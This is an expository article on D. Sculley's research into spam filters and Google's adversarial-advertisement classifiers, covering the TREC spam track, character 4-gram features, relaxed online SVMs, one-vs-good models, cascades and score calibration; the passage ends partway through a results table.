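# D. Sculley's work on spam filtering and adversarial advertisements

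## Spam, bad advertisements and how filters are tested

The machine-learning researcher D. Sculley worked from 2006 to 2011 on filters that other people were trying to evade. The early papers, on email spam, list Sculley's affiliation as Tufts University, and *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) lists it as Google. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Kaggle gets a new ‘master’*, Sculley later became a director of engineering at Google Brain and then chief executive of Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. A footnote in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) reads "Work done at Kaggle", which suggests that Sculley had left by then.

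A filter of this kind is a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate email (called ham), or harmful and acceptable advertisements. It learns from past items that people have labeled. A learning algorithm finds which features go with each label, and the program uses these associations to classify new items.

### An opponent who adapts

Spammers earn money from a filter's mistakes and try to cause more of them, whereas most classifiers have no opponent. Nobody profits when a program misreads a handwritten postcode, for example, and people don't change their handwriting to fool it. *Email Spam Filtering*, a survey of the field (Cormack, 2008), defines spam as unwanted communication that its sender means to deliver indiscriminately, in spite of measures to stop it. When a mail server accepts a message, the spammer learns something about whether the address is valid and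 what sort of filter protects it, and can adjust the next batch. Trying again costs almost nothing, and by Cormack's account, spam can turn a profit if perhaps one recipient in ten thousand responds, or fewer.

Suppose a filter has learned that the word "viagra" is a strong sign of spam. The spammer writes "v1agra" or "viaagra", or puts full stops between the letters. A person can still read the word, but a filter that works with whole words has no record of these spellings. In *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*, Sculley, Wachman and Brodley described such substitutions, repetitions and insertions, usually called obfuscation, as common practice among spammers.

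In advertising, the opponent might be someone who sells fake designer watches as real ones. If Google blocks the advertisement, the seller can respell the brand name and submit it again, or can show a harmless web page at first and change it later. Sculley and colleagues at Google therefore used features that tolerate odd spellings, and stored a snapshot of each advertisement when a person labelled it, because the content might be different the next day. Besides counterfeits, the categories of bad advertisement were impossible weight-loss claims, hidden charges, pages that imitate another site to collect personal details, and pages that install malicious software.

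The stream of items changes over time, which researchers call concept drift, and some of the change is deliberate. A filter that was trained last year and hasn't been updated since is likely to get worse.

### Linear classifiers, the margin and C

Sculley's filters were mostly linear classifiers. A linear classifier holds one number, a weight, for each feature an item might have. It classifies an item by adding up the weights of the features present. A positive total means spam and a negative total means ham.

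An invented filter might have only three features, the words "pills" (weight +2.0), "free" (+0.5) and "meeting" (−1.5). The message "free pills" scores 2.5, so the filter marks it as spam. "Free lunch at the meeting" scores 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, so the filter marks it as ham. A spammer can use the same arithmetic to evade the filter. Changing "pills" to "p1lls" in the first message removes the 2.0, and adding "meeting" lowers the total to −1.0, so the message reaches the inbox. Real filters have far more features and usually add a constant to the total, but they work in the same way.

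Many different sets of weights could sort the same training messages correctly, and learning algorithms differ in which set they pick. If each message is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the weights define a flat boundary with spam on one side and ham on the other. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between itself and the nearest messages on either side. The wide margin is meant to keep a new message on the correct side even if it differs a little from the old ones.

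Real mail seldom separates cleanly, so an SVM has to balance a wide margin against errors on the training messages. Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs for Spam Filtering*, give the standard formula for the quantity that training minimises:

½‖w‖² + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

The first term is half the sum of the squared weights, and smaller weights mean a wider margin. The second term measures errors. Training aims to score every spam message at +1 or higher and every ham message at −1 or lower, and ξ is the amount by which a message misses its target.

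C sets how much each shortfall counts. In the three-word filter, a ham newsletter whose only known word is "free" scores +0.5 when it should score −1 or lower, so its shortfall is 1.5. If C is 0.01, the newsletter adds only 0.015 to the total and has little effect on training. If C is 100, it adds 150, and the algorithm will move the boundary a long way and accept a narrow margin to classify that one newsletter correctly. In principle, a high C looks risky because it makes the filter fit individual messages too closely, including any that people have labelled wrongly.

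### The TREC spam track

Comparing filters requires shared mail and a shared procedure, and the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) supplied both in its spam track from 2005 to 2007. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) report that the track used ten collections of mail, totalling 721,461 messages, and had thirty-five participants and more than a thousand experimental runs. They call it the largest and most realistic laboratory evaluation up to that time. Gordon Cormack, of the University of Waterloo, coordinated the track, so this praise comes from an organiser, though the numbers are hard to dispute.

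Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (2006) describes how the track tested spam filters. The test software passed messages to the filter one at a time, in chronological order. For each message, the filter returned a verdict, spam or ham, and a score for how spam-like the message was. The software then supplied the true label, which human judges had decided beforehand, and the filter could update itself before the next message. This is online filtering, which has no separate training set because the filter is tested on each message and then learns from it. The rules also barred filters from using the network and limited them to one gigabyte of memory and an average of two seconds per message.

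The track's main measure, (1-ROCA)%, uses only the filter's scores and ignores its verdicts. The name comes from the area under a curve that plots one kind of error against the other. The measure is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen ham message gets a more spam-like score than a randomly chosen spam message. A perfect filter gets 0 and random scoring gets 50. A value of 0.01 means that one such pair in 10,000 is in the wrong order.

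The measure doesn't show how many messages a filter misjudged. The public English corpus of 2006 held 12,910 ham and 24,912 spam messages, which makes about 322 million pairs. The best filter in that year's basic test scored 0.054 percent, so it put roughly 174,000 pairs in the wrong order. Seven ham messages that each scored above every spam message would produce that figure, and so would a large number of ham messages that each scored slightly above a few spam messages. Two such filters would get the same score, but users would notice the difference because the first would put seven legitimate messages deep among the spam.

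The basic test is also easier than real use, because it assumes a user who corrects every mistake instantly and never gets a correction wrong. The organisers knew that no such user exists, and in 2006 they added a second test in which the true label arrived after a delay that averaged between 500 and 1,000 messages, depending on the corpus. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) reports that errors roughly tripled on the English corpus when labels were delayed. The error score of the leading filter, an open-source program called OSBF-Lua, rose from 0.054 to 0.167, and that of the Tufts entry, which was close behind it, rose from 0.060 to 0.204. A third test, of active learning, gave filters a set of unlabelled mail and let them choose which messages a person should label.

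Privacy made realistic mail hard to obtain. For the 2006 English corpus, the organisers collected ham from the web, added spam from May 2006, and rewrote the spam's headers to make it look as if it had gone to the same people at the same time. A filter could in principle score well by detecting the forged headers instead of the spam. The organisers looked for signs of the forgery and removed a handful, such as wrong uses of daylight saving time. They also ran every filter on two private mailboxes that participants never saw. One of these was harder than the public mail, but the results were broadly consistent, which is some reassurance that the public results weren't an artefact of how the corpus was built.

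Cormack found that the track's 2006 mail was no harder to filter than the 2005 mail, that both the best and the median filter had improved, and that spammers had not defeated filters that work from a message's content. These results don't fit well with the common belief at the time that filtering methods become obsolete as fast as people invent them. They are decent evidence about spam in general, but weaker evidence about any particular filter. The test replays recorded mail, so the people who wrote the spam could not respond to the filters being tested.

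### Precision, recall and the cost of errors

A filter needs a cut-off score above which it blocks items. Raising the cut-off lets through more legitimate mail, or ham, but also more spam, and lowering it does the reverse. This trade-off is usually tolerable in email because blocked messages go to a quarantine folder, where users can search for lost mail, and some filters let users set the cut-off themselves.

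For advertisements, precision and recall are more useful terms. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall is the share of bad items that the filter flags. Suppose 1,000 of a million advertisements are bad, and a filter flags 1,200, of which 900 are bad. Its precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 90 per cent. It has blocked 300 honest advertisements and left 100 bad ones running. A stricter cut-off might flag only 500, of which 495 are bad. Precision would then rise to 99 per cent, but recall would fall to 49.5 per cent, and 505 bad advertisements would keep running.

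Sculley and colleagues said that Google could accept neither kind of error, because both "carry extremely high misclassification cost". They gave no figures, but they presumably meant that an honest advertiser who is blocked loses business, while a dishonest one who gets through may infect a user's computer or steal their bank details. There is also no equivalent of a quarantine folder, because people have already clicked on a bad advertisement by the time anybody notices it. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires separating good advertisements from bad ones more accurately, or getting help with the doubtful cases, many of which Google's system passed to human experts.

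The problem is worse when bad items are rare. Suppose a filter catches every bad item and wrongly flags one good item in a thousand. On the 2006 English corpus, where about two thirds of the messages were spam, it would raise some 13 false alarms and nearly 25,000 correct ones. Among the million imagined advertisements, it would raise 999 false alarms and 1,000 correct ones, so about half of the advertisements it blocked would be legitimate. A filter could therefore do very well on the spam track and still be unusable for advertising.

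### The dispute over support vector machines

The debate over email spam filters at the time was about speed. Sculley and Wachman describe a split between academics, who favoured SVMs, and practitioners, who mostly used a simpler method called Naive Bayes. In a 2007 talk announcement (*CMU ML lunch*), Sculley called the debate long-standing.

Naive Bayes counts how often each word appears in spam and in ham, then combines the counts as if words occurred independently of one another. It is called "naive" because this assumption is false. Training is very fast because a new message only adds to the counts, so the work grows in proportion to the amount of mail. SVM training time typically grows with the square of the number of examples, so ten times the mail takes a hundred times the work. This nearly rules out SVMs for a large email provider, whose spam filter must keep learning. The two methods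 take the same amount of work to classify a message, since both just run through the features it contains.

Academics had good reason to prefer SVMs, which gave the best known results on text classification in general, but they had no demonstration on spam that arrives one message at a time. The track had not provided one. Cormack remarked that machine-learning methods other than Naive Bayes and its relatives were conspicuously absent in 2005, and the best filter that year relied on data compression. An earlier comparison in the online setting had even found that SVMs did less well than other methods. Sculley and Wachman pointed out that this comparison had left C at a low default value, although still earlier work had found that spam filtering needs a high one.

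That is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned SVM would win. The practitioners seem to have had the better case on the evidence available at the start of 2007. Their method worked, and SVMs needed much more computation without anyone having yet shown that they were better at filtering spam. Sculley and Wachman set out to test whether they were, and then to reduce the computation with an approximation they named the relaxed online SVM, or ROSVM.

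## Spam filtering with relaxed online support vector machines

### Disguised words and 4-grams

An SVM needs a list of features to learn from messages. Spammers had already made words, the obvious choice, unreliable by varying their spelling. In *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space*, Sculley, Wachman and Brodley listed the 25 most common spellings of "Viagra" in the 2005 TREC spam, including "Vi@gra", "V|agra", "Viiagrra" and "visagra". Hundreds of others appeared less often.

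The programmer Paul Graham argued in 2002 that a filter would learn the common misspellings by itself, given enough mail. Sculley and colleagues thought that any word has too many possible misspellings, each too rare for a filter to learn. Spammers can also join two words by deleting the space between them, "likethis". A filter with a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need 2.5 billion more entries to cover every such pair.

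Their alternative came from biology, where researchers compare genes that mutate when single letters are substituted, inserted or deleted. The program records which runs of k consecutive characters occur in the text, but not where they occur. With k = 4, the runs are called 4-grams, and "Viagra" contains three: Viag, iagr and agra. A misspelling changes only the runs that include the altered letters.

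| Spelling in the 2005 spam | 4-grams | Shared with "Viagra" |
|---|---|---|
| Viagraa | Viag, iagr, agra, graa | 3 |
| Viiagra | Viia, iiag, iagr, agra | 2 |
| Viagrra | Viag, iagr, agrr, grra | 2 |
| Viaagrra | Viaa, iaag, aagr, agrr, grra | 0 |
| Vi@gra | Vi@g, i@gr, @gra | 0 |

"Viaagrra" has no 4-grams in common with the correct spelling, but it shares "agrr" and "grra" with "Viagrra". A filter trained on labelled spam containing "Viagrra" already has weights for those two 4-grams, so one misspelling helps it catch another. Spaces and punctuation also count as characters, so "Vi@gra" followed by a space still shares "gra" plus the space with the correct spelling. Capital and lower-case letters count as different characters, so the filter has to learn "VIAGRA" and "viagra" separately.

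The Tufts group added a kind of wildcard to handle spellings like "Vi@gra". For each run of characters, their program also recorded the run without its second character. Both "iagr" and "i@gr" then yield "igr", so the two spellings share a feature. This at most doubles the number of features.

The features are yes-or-no values, so a spammer gains nothing by repeating an innocent word fifty times. The program also scales every message's features to the same overall size, which gives some protection against very short messages that contain little for a filter to use.

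### The TREC 2006 entry

For the 2006 track, the group paired these features with a perceptron, a much simpler learner than an SVM. The perceptron starts with all weights at zero and updates them when a message falls on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side but too close to it. It raises the weights of the message's features if the message is spam and lowers them if it is ham. Each update takes a single pass through those features because the perceptron doesn't search for the best boundary.

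The entry came second overall. In Cormack's pooled results for the four corpora, its best version scored 0.0370, and the winner, OSBF-Lua, scored 0.0295. With delayed labels, the entry had the lowest error, 0.1079, and the next group's best was 0.1667.

It also had the best score on the Chinese corpus, 0.0023, but this result is doubtful. Many filters did extremely well on that corpus, and Sculley and colleagues acknowledged that it might be flawed as a benchmark. Its ham came from a mailing list and its spam from a trap address, so a filter might have succeeded by recognising the mailing list. The organisers removed structural differences between them, but Cormack still found the corpus "quite easy to classify" in a trial run. The Tufts group offered another explanation, that a short run of characters carries more information in Chinese than in English, and both explanations could be true.

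The same doubt applies to the delayed-label result. When labels came late, OSBF-Lua's leading version beat the best Tufts version on all three non-Chinese corpora. Chinese mail made up about two fifths of the pooled messages, so the Tufts lead probably depends on the Chinese corpus, which may be flawed.

Two versions of the filter ran out of memory on the English corpus, so the group cut the input from the first 200,000 characters of each message to the first 3,000. The shorter input also improved accuracy, lowering one version's error from 0.062 to 0.040, but this came too late for the official results. The group kept the limit in its later email filters.

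Sculley and Wachman dropped the wildcards in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, reporting in a footnote that wildcards and gaps added nothing to plain 4-grams once they used ROSVM. They gave no figures for this. Plain 4-grams already form a very large feature set, with about 4.3 billion possible and 3.7 million present in the 2007 corpus.

### The full SVM on a stream of mail

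Sculley and Wachman first tested whether an SVM was worth approximating. They set C to 100 after trials on a separate collection of 6,034 messages, where values of 10 or more worked well and values below 1 did badly. On the public TREC corpora of 2005 and 2006, the SVM with 4-grams scored 0.008 and 0.023 (lower is better), compared with 0.019 and 0.054 for the track's winners. Only a combination of 53 filters did better, at 0.007 and 0.020.

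The comparison slightly favours the SVM, because Sculley and Wachman worked later with public data, while the track's entrants had competed on mail they hadn't seen. But Sculley and Wachman tuned C on other data, and the SVM's lead is large. The academics who advocated SVMs were right about their accuracy.

The practitioners were right that online support vector machines need a lot of computation. Filtering the 2005 corpus took 242,160 seconds of processor time, or nearly three days. This averaged 2.6 seconds per message, more than the two seconds the track allowed. Using words as features cut the total to 66,478 seconds but raised the error from 0.008 to 0.015.

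### How ROSVM cuts the work

Retraining makes a full online SVM computationally demanding. Let f(x) be the filter's score for a message x, and let y be +1 if the message is spam and −1 if it is ham. The product y·f(x) is positive when the filter is right, and it grows as the score moves further from zero on the correct side. The SVM retrains on all the mail so far whenever this product is below 1, so each retraining involves more messages than the last.

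Training gives each past message a number α between 0 and C. A spam message raises the weights of its features in proportion to its α, and a ham message lowers them in proportion to its own. Each of the filter's weights is the sum of these contributions. A program called a solver adjusts the αs over repeated passes until it finds the best boundary.

ROSVM relaxes this procedure in three ways:

1. The solver adjusts α only for the last p messages. When a message drops out of this window, its α stays frozen at its latest value.
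2. The filter retrains only if y·f(x) falls below a threshold m, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With m = 0.8, a ham message that scores −0.9 triggers no retraining, although it would in the full SVM. With m = 0, only outright mistakes do.
3. The solver makes one pass over the window and stops, even if another pass would improve the boundary. The next retraining starts from the weights that this one left behind, so the solver can finish the job later.

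The filter keeps what it learned from messages that have left the window. If a rare misspelling last appeared 50,000 messages ago, its 4-grams may still have the weights they had then, because no later message has changed them. But the filter no longer adjusts its weights to fit those old messages. Suppose "pills" got a high weight from last year's spam, and the user now takes a job at a pharmacy. A full SVM keeps last year's spam in its training set, which pushes the weight back up at every retraining. In ROSVM the old spam's contribution to the weight is fixed, and the new ham can outweigh it.

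None of the three shortcuts guarantees the widest possible margin. Sculley and Wachman called the heavy computation needed to guarantee it "overkill" because spam filtering worked best with a high C, which gives the margin little importance.

They conjectured that obfuscation was the reason. Spammers keep changing their spelling, so some strong signs of spam appear in only a few messages, and a learner set to favor a wide margin may give them too little weight. This is plausible because no message can have an α above C. When C is low, a spelling that occurs in two messages can't gain much weight, however strongly it indicates spam, but it can when C is 100.

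Each shortcut had little effect on accuracy when tested alone. Windows of 500 to 10,000 messages performed almost as well as the full history, and accuracy suffered only with windows smaller than 100. Limiting the solver to one pass made essentially no difference to accuracy and saved a moderate amount of time. Lowering m to about 0.7 did not reduce accuracy, and lowering it further reduced accuracy slightly. Sculley and Wachman then combined all three shortcuts, with p = 10,000 and m = 0.8.

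| Corpus | Filter | (1-ROCA)% | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| trec05p-1 (92,189 messages) | Full SVM | 0.0084 | 242,160 |
| trec05p-1 | ROSVM | 0.0090 | 24,720 |
| trec06p (37,822 messages) | Full SVM | 0.0232 | 87,519 |
| trec06p | ROSVM | 0.0240 | 18,541 |

The loss of accuracy is tiny, well within the margin of error. ROSVM was 9.8 times faster on the 2005 corpus, which supports the paper's description of it as an order of magnitude more efficient, but only 4.7 times faster on the 2006 corpus. A window of 10,000 covers more than a quarter of that smaller corpus, so there was probably less time to save. With a window of 100, ROSVM was about 13 times faster on a small collection of blog comments and about 23 times faster on a small collection of fake blogs, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

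For a mail provider, the growth in computation as messages accumulate matters more than the exact ratio. The work needed to retrain ROSVM depends on p, not on the total number of messages seen, even when that total is in the millions. This removed practitioners' main objection to SVMs, at least in the laboratory.

### Missing labels in the 2007 tests

These results all assumed a user who labels every message immediately. The 2007 track also tested filters that stop getting labels, or get them from only some people. Its mail was more realistic than the previous year's. According to *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007), it consisted of everything that one server received between 8 April and 6 July 2007, so the organisers did not need to forge headers.

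Sculley and Wachman entered three versions of ROSVM. One, tftS1F, used a window of only 500 messages, m = 0.8 and one pass. It processed all 75,419 messages in 224 seconds, not counting the time to convert text into features. The table combines its scores with the error counts from NIST's official result sheets, the *tft* pages. NIST is the US standards institute that runs TREC.

| Labels supplied to tftS1F | (1-ROCA)%, with 95% interval | Ham marked as spam | Spam marked as ham |
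|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 0.0099 (0.0032–0.0308) | 60 | 24 |
| First 10,000 messages only | 0.0214 (0.0140–0.0330) | 191 | 29 |
| 30,388 messages, from some users only | 0.0878 (0.0771–0.1000) | 436 | 841 |

With full labels, the filter was close to the limit of what the corpus could measure. Sculley and Wachman traced a jump in its error to a single message, a German stock tip in capital letters that the corpus lists as ham. There were 25,220 ham messages, so rating one of them as more spam-like than all the spam adds 0.004 to the error. This probable labelling mistake may account for up to two fifths of the filter's error.

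The error doubled when the labels stopped after 10,000 messages, roughly the first twelve days if the mail arrived evenly. The two intervals overlap, but the filters differ much more at a strict cut-off. At a cut-off that loses one ham message in a thousand, the fully trained filter lets through 0.11 per cent of the spam, about 55 messages. The filter trained only on the early labels lets through 6 per cent, about 3,000 messages, according to NIST's *tft* figures for the second test.

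Sculley and Wachman read the decline as measurable concept drift, but it could also have come from a lack of training data. The filter had 65,000 fewer labels to learn from, and would probably have done worse even if the mail had never changed. A filter that falls behind changing mail should get steadily worse, but NIST's overview of the track reported no substantial "de-learning" as the delay grew. Voorhees, in *Overview of TREC 2007*, likewise wrote that longer delays did not appear to hurt more than shorter ones. If spammers had been changing their disguises, the filter should also have missed more spam, but it missed only 5 more spam messages while blocking 131 more legitimate ones.

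The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, however. Another of the Tufts filters, which could choose 1,000 messages to label from anywhere in the stream, scored 0.0144, better than any of the three did with the first 10,000. Choosing messages carefully might have helped as much as having recent ones. Training one filter on 10,000 old messages and another on 10,000 recent ones, then testing both on the same later mail, could separate the two effects.

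The third test's result surprised Sculley and Wachman most. The filter had three times as many labels as in the second test but four times the error. It scored 0.0167 on the mail of the users who supplied the labels and 1.82, about a hundred times worse, on everyone else's. Training on everybody's mail left the first group's score almost unchanged at 0.0171. They concluded that one shared filter might work as well as individual ones, but that a filter trained for one person might fail for another.

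The second half of that conclusion needs some caution because many of the other mailboxes were not ordinary. According to NIST's overview, the server had many disused accounts that still attracted spam, and the organisers added decoy addresses that they had published on the web and signed up to various services. The scores also imply that these mailboxes held very little ham. An overall error of 0.0878 per cent allows about 1.1 million ham–spam pairs in the wrong order. The error on the other mailboxes was 1.82 per cent, so they can have contributed at most 61 million pairs in total, and no more than about 1,400 of their 45,031 messages can have been ham. The filter clearly failed on that mail, but the result is weaker evidence of how it would have done for a second person with a normal inbox.

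The filter failed differently in this test than it did with early labels. By NIST's *tft* figures, it missed 841 spam messages instead of 29, so it had trouble with spam sent to addresses it knew nothing about, as well as with unfamiliar ham.

### Attacks on the filter and Gmail's later defence

Sculley and Wachman tested ROSVM on recorded mail, so spammers could not adapt to it. ROSVM works because a flat boundary can separate nearly all spam from nearly all ham, and they warned that this property "may be subject to attack". Their filters seemed to withstand spam padded with ham-like words, but they had not tested more sophisticated attacks. If spam and ham began to overlap, the high C would become a disadvantage.

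Large mail services have since faced more elaborate disguises than "Vi@gra". Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) lists homoglyphs, invisible characters and keyword stuffing. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a". A reader can't see the difference, but a program treats the result as a different word.

Google's response in Gmail was RETVec, a component that turns words into lists of numbers for a classifier to use. *RETVec*, the paper that introduced it, describes much the same problem with misspelt words that the Tufts group had, and adds that spammers misspell far more than ordinary users do. A 4-gram filter learns disguised spellings from labelled spam as they turn up, whereas Google trained RETVec in advance to tolerate them. According to the project's description, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Defense Against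 Spam and Malicious Emails* (2023), the training covers insertions, deletions, typing errors, homoglyphs and the substitution of digits for letters.

9to5Google's *Gmail spam detection has received its ‘largest defense upgrades in recent years’* reported a 38 per cent boost to detection. The figure presumably describes the text classifier alone, or the spam that used to get through, because Gmail was surely already catching more than about 73 per cent of all spam, and a 38 per cent increase on that would exceed 100 per cent. Unlike the TREC scores, the figure comes from a private mail stream, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

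## How Google's system classified advertisements

A spam filter chooses between two labels. Google's advertising system also had to identify which policy an advertisement broke, and it had far more material to process. Sculley and colleagues described millions of advertisers and billions of landing pages, the web pages that open when a user clicks on an advertisement.

### From the landing page to a decision

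An advertisement might offer "R0lex watches, 90% off" and link to a shop selling fakes. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages, would download the shop's page. Other programs would then turn the advertisement, the page and the advertiser's account into features. Google used nine groups of features, and the right-hand column gives invented examples of what each might detect.

| Feature group | Possible signal from the watch shop |
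|---|---|
| Natural language | The word "replica", or terms related to it |
| Strings | "R0lex" as a near match for the brand name, as in the spam filters |
| Page structure | A layout that many fake shops share |
| Page type | A list of goods for sale, not a blog post |
| Crawl results | An odd response from the shop's server |
| Links | A redirect to a different site |
| Images and video | Photographs of branded watches |
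| Advertiser account | An account opened yesterday |
| Policy-specific | A hand-built test for counterfeit goods |

Sculley and colleagues did not report how much each group of features contributed, but results from a later Google system give some idea. *ALF* (Rajagopalan, Vronsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that evaluates whole advertisers and now runs in Google's advertising safety system. The researchers tested it with parts of its input removed and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On financial fraud, the model scored 0.90 with only structured data, such as account age and billing details, and 0.45 with only text, images and video. On harm to users, such as phishing, the scores were 0.63 and 0.31. Part of the reason may be that faking an account's history takes more effort than respelling a brand name.

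Many models then score the advertisement, and the system combines their decisions. If confidence in the combined decision is high enough, the system blocks or allows the advertisement automatically. Otherwise, it may send the advertisement to a human expert.

The models screened for counterfeits, impossible claims, hidden charges, phishing (pages that imitate another site), malware, threats to user safety (such as false medical or financial claims), and arbitrage, in which the landing page exists mainly to show more advertisements. The paper presents this list as partial.

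### One model for each kind of abuse

Google ran several types of classifier, including variants of Naive Bayes, the method practitioners had preferred for spam. Sculley and colleagues found that sets of linear classifiers, one for each kind of abuse, worked best.

The usual way to train such a set is one-vs-all, which teaches each model to separate its own class from all the others. This can go wrong when classes overlap. Suppose the watch shop also hides a monthly charge, and a reviewer labels it only for its billing. Training would then use the shop as a negative example for the counterfeit model, which might lower the weight of "replica".

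The Google team instead used a method they called one-vs-good. They trained each model to separate one kind of abuse from good advertisements, using only examples of those two classes. The watch shop stays out of the counterfeit model's training data unless somebody labels it as counterfeit. When a similar shop turns up, both the billing model and the counterfeit model can flag it. Where several kinds of abuse overlapped heavily, the team trained an extra model to separate the whole group from good advertisements. Seven kinds of abuse need seven models plus any extras, while another standard method, which trains a model for every pair of classes, would need 28.

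A drawback of one-vs-good is that the counterfeit model is not trained to distinguish counterfeits from other abuse. It might also flag a phishing page, which the system would be right to block but could record as the wrong violation. Sculley and colleagues argued for the method on the grounds that the classes overlap, but they published no comparison with the alternatives.

### Learning from pairs

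An ordinary SVM handles rare classes badly because it adds up the shortfalls of all its training examples, so a large class can outweigh a small one. Suppose there are 1,000 bad advertisements and 999,000 good ones. A model that scored every advertisement at −1, the target for a good one, would have no shortfall on the good advertisements and a shortfall of 2 on each bad one. Its average shortfall would be only 0.002 per advertisement, even though it would miss every bad one.

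Engineers can make errors on the rare class count for more, but then they have to tune the extra weights. The Google team preferred a ROC-SVM, which learns from pairs of one bad advertisement and one good one. If f is the model's score, training minimises

(λ/2)‖w‖² + the sum over all pairs of max(0, 1 − (f(bad) − f(good)))

The first term favours a wide margin, and a higher λ gives the margin more importance, whereas a higher C gives it less. The second term grows whenever a bad advertisement fails to outscore a good one by at least 1. A model that gives every advertisement the same score has a shortfall of 1 on every pair, so ignoring the rare class doesn't reduce this term. The imagined training set has 999 million pairs, but the algorithm only needs a random sample of them. The spam track's (1-ROCA)% measures how many pairs are in the wrong order, so training a ROC-SVM optimises something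 close to that measure.

Sculley and colleagues reported that switching from a standard SVM improved recall "by as much as 15%" at the threshold for automatic blocking. This is a best case, and they did not give the starting recall. If it was 40 per cent, the new figure could be 46 or 55 per cent, depending on whether they meant a relative increase or percentage points.

### Why the cascade has two stages

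For some kinds of abuse, a single ROC-SVM found too few bad advertisements at the precision that automatic blocking required. Google handled these with a cascade, in which a coarse model shared by all the difficult kinds cleared plainly good advertisements and the rest went to precise models, one for each kind.

If the coarse model clears 95 per cent of the 999,000 good advertisements and 1 per cent of the 1,000 bad ones, the precise models receive 49,950 good advertisements and 990 bad ones. The share of bad advertisements rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 51, and these models can be devoted to distinguishing them from good ones that look similar. The precise models can't recover the ten bad advertisements that the coarse model cleared, so the coarse model needs high recall, while its precision matters much less.

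Some methods produce cascades with dozens of stages. Sculley and colleagues tried a range of designs and settled on two stages because additional stages took a lot of manual work to tune and made the system harder to maintain. Cascades are also prone to overfitting, or learning quirks of the training data that don't hold for new items. The team countered this by forcing many of the coarse model's weights to exactly zero. This also saved memory, which mattered because there were billions of possible features.

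Sculley and his colleagues published graphs comparing the cascades with single models on three difficult kinds of abuse. At high precision, the cascades found more bad advertisements. When a single model did better at lower precision, the system could use it to choose advertisements for human review.

Google has since put filters that need little computing power in front of much larger models. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for sexual content among 400 million image advertisements. Simple rules, similarity searches and older models cut these to about 400,000, or 0.1 per cent, for a large language model to review. The system then copied the verdicts to similar images. It labelled roughly twice as many images as a model without this review, and with higher precision. Qiao and colleagues filtered first because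 running the language model on every image would have taken too much computing power, whereas the team behind the 2011 cascade wanted better accuracy on difficult classes.

The 2011 system retrained dozens or hundreds of models on terabytes of data. Reading and parsing the data took far longer than learning from it, so hundreds of machines prepared the data in parallel and a single machine then trained each model, often within minutes.

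### Keeping thresholds valid

Retraining can change what a score means. Suppose the system blocks every advertisement that scores above 2.0, and 99 per cent of those scoring exactly 2.0 are bad. In the retrained model that figure might be 95 per cent, so an advertisement at the cut-off would be five times as likely to be honest. A ROC-SVM is especially prone to this because it learns from the differences in score between pairs of advertisements, and these differences don't set a fixed zero for the scores.

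Sculley and colleagues calibrated each model to avoid resetting thresholds by hand. They held back some labelled advertisements from training and used them to learn a function that converts a score into the probability that the advertisement is bad. A threshold of 0.99 then means the same thing in every version of the model.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues returned to the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), arguing that such systems are quick to build but hard to maintain. "Technical debt" is a software engineering term for the later work created by moving quickly. They warned that a threshold set by hand may stop being valid when a model updates, and cited the advertising system as an example of a remedy, saying that it learned its thresholds from held-out data. The 2011 paper instead describes calibrating the scores so that the thresholds could stay fixed,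 which has much the same practical effect. Rajagopalan and colleagues made the same case for calibration in 2025. Their model's probabilities help to decide whether to suspend an account or ask the advertiser for identification, and they did not want to retune those decisions after every upgrade.

Calibration is only reliable while new advertisements resemble the held-out ones. If sellers find a new disguise, a model might give a probability of 0.02 to advertisements that are mostly bad. Google therefore also required a retrained model to pass tests of precision and recall before release. Once it was live, engineers monitored the distributions of its input features and scores and the rate at which it blocked advertisements, and treated a sudden change in any of these as a warning. For instance, a broken crawler that returned empty pages would change the distribution of input features. A seller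 who changed tactics slowly might not trigger any of these alarms, but the team also estimated overall quality from samples that people had labelled.

In 2015, Sculley and colleagues added advice that the earlier paper lacks. They recommended comparing the share of items that a model predicts to be bad with the share that people find to be bad, which could expose the new disguise. They also recommended limiting how many actions, such as marking messages as spam, a system may take before it alerts a person. For urgent problems they favoured automatic responses, because people can take too long to answer an alert.

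They also warned against "correction cascades", in which each model learns to correct the output of the one before it, until nobody can improve any of them without making the whole system worse. The precise models in the advertising cascade classify advertisements directly instead of correcting the coarse model's scores. But they still depend on the coarse model, which determines the advertisements they train on, so a change to it affects them all. This is a mild form of the same problem, and because the cascade has only two stages, engineers have just one such dependency to manage.

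The one-vs-good models depend on each other much less, and in 2015 Sculley and colleagues cited them as an example of keeping models separate. They called the classes "disjoint", although overlap between the classes was the original reason for the design. The 2015 paper is useful as advice from experience, but it isn't independent evidence that the 2011 design worked, because Sculley was the lead author of both papers and the later one contains no new measurements of the advertising system.

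### Published results and outside evidence

The 2011 results don't show how accurate the system was. Sculley and colleagues rescaled the precision and recall values in their cascade graphs to hide sensitive data. A reader can still see which curve is higher, but a gap that fills half the graph could be 40 percentage points or 2. Sculley and colleagues gave no error rates for the system as a whole, and Google both operated and evaluated it.

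Rajagopalan and colleagues did not disclose how their model selects which of an advertiser's images, videos and landing pages to examine, explaining that a seller could use the details to avoid detection. They did publish unscaled figures for three unnamed policies on financial abuse.

| Policy | Precision, old model | Precision, ALF | Recall, old model | Recall, ALF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.3% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
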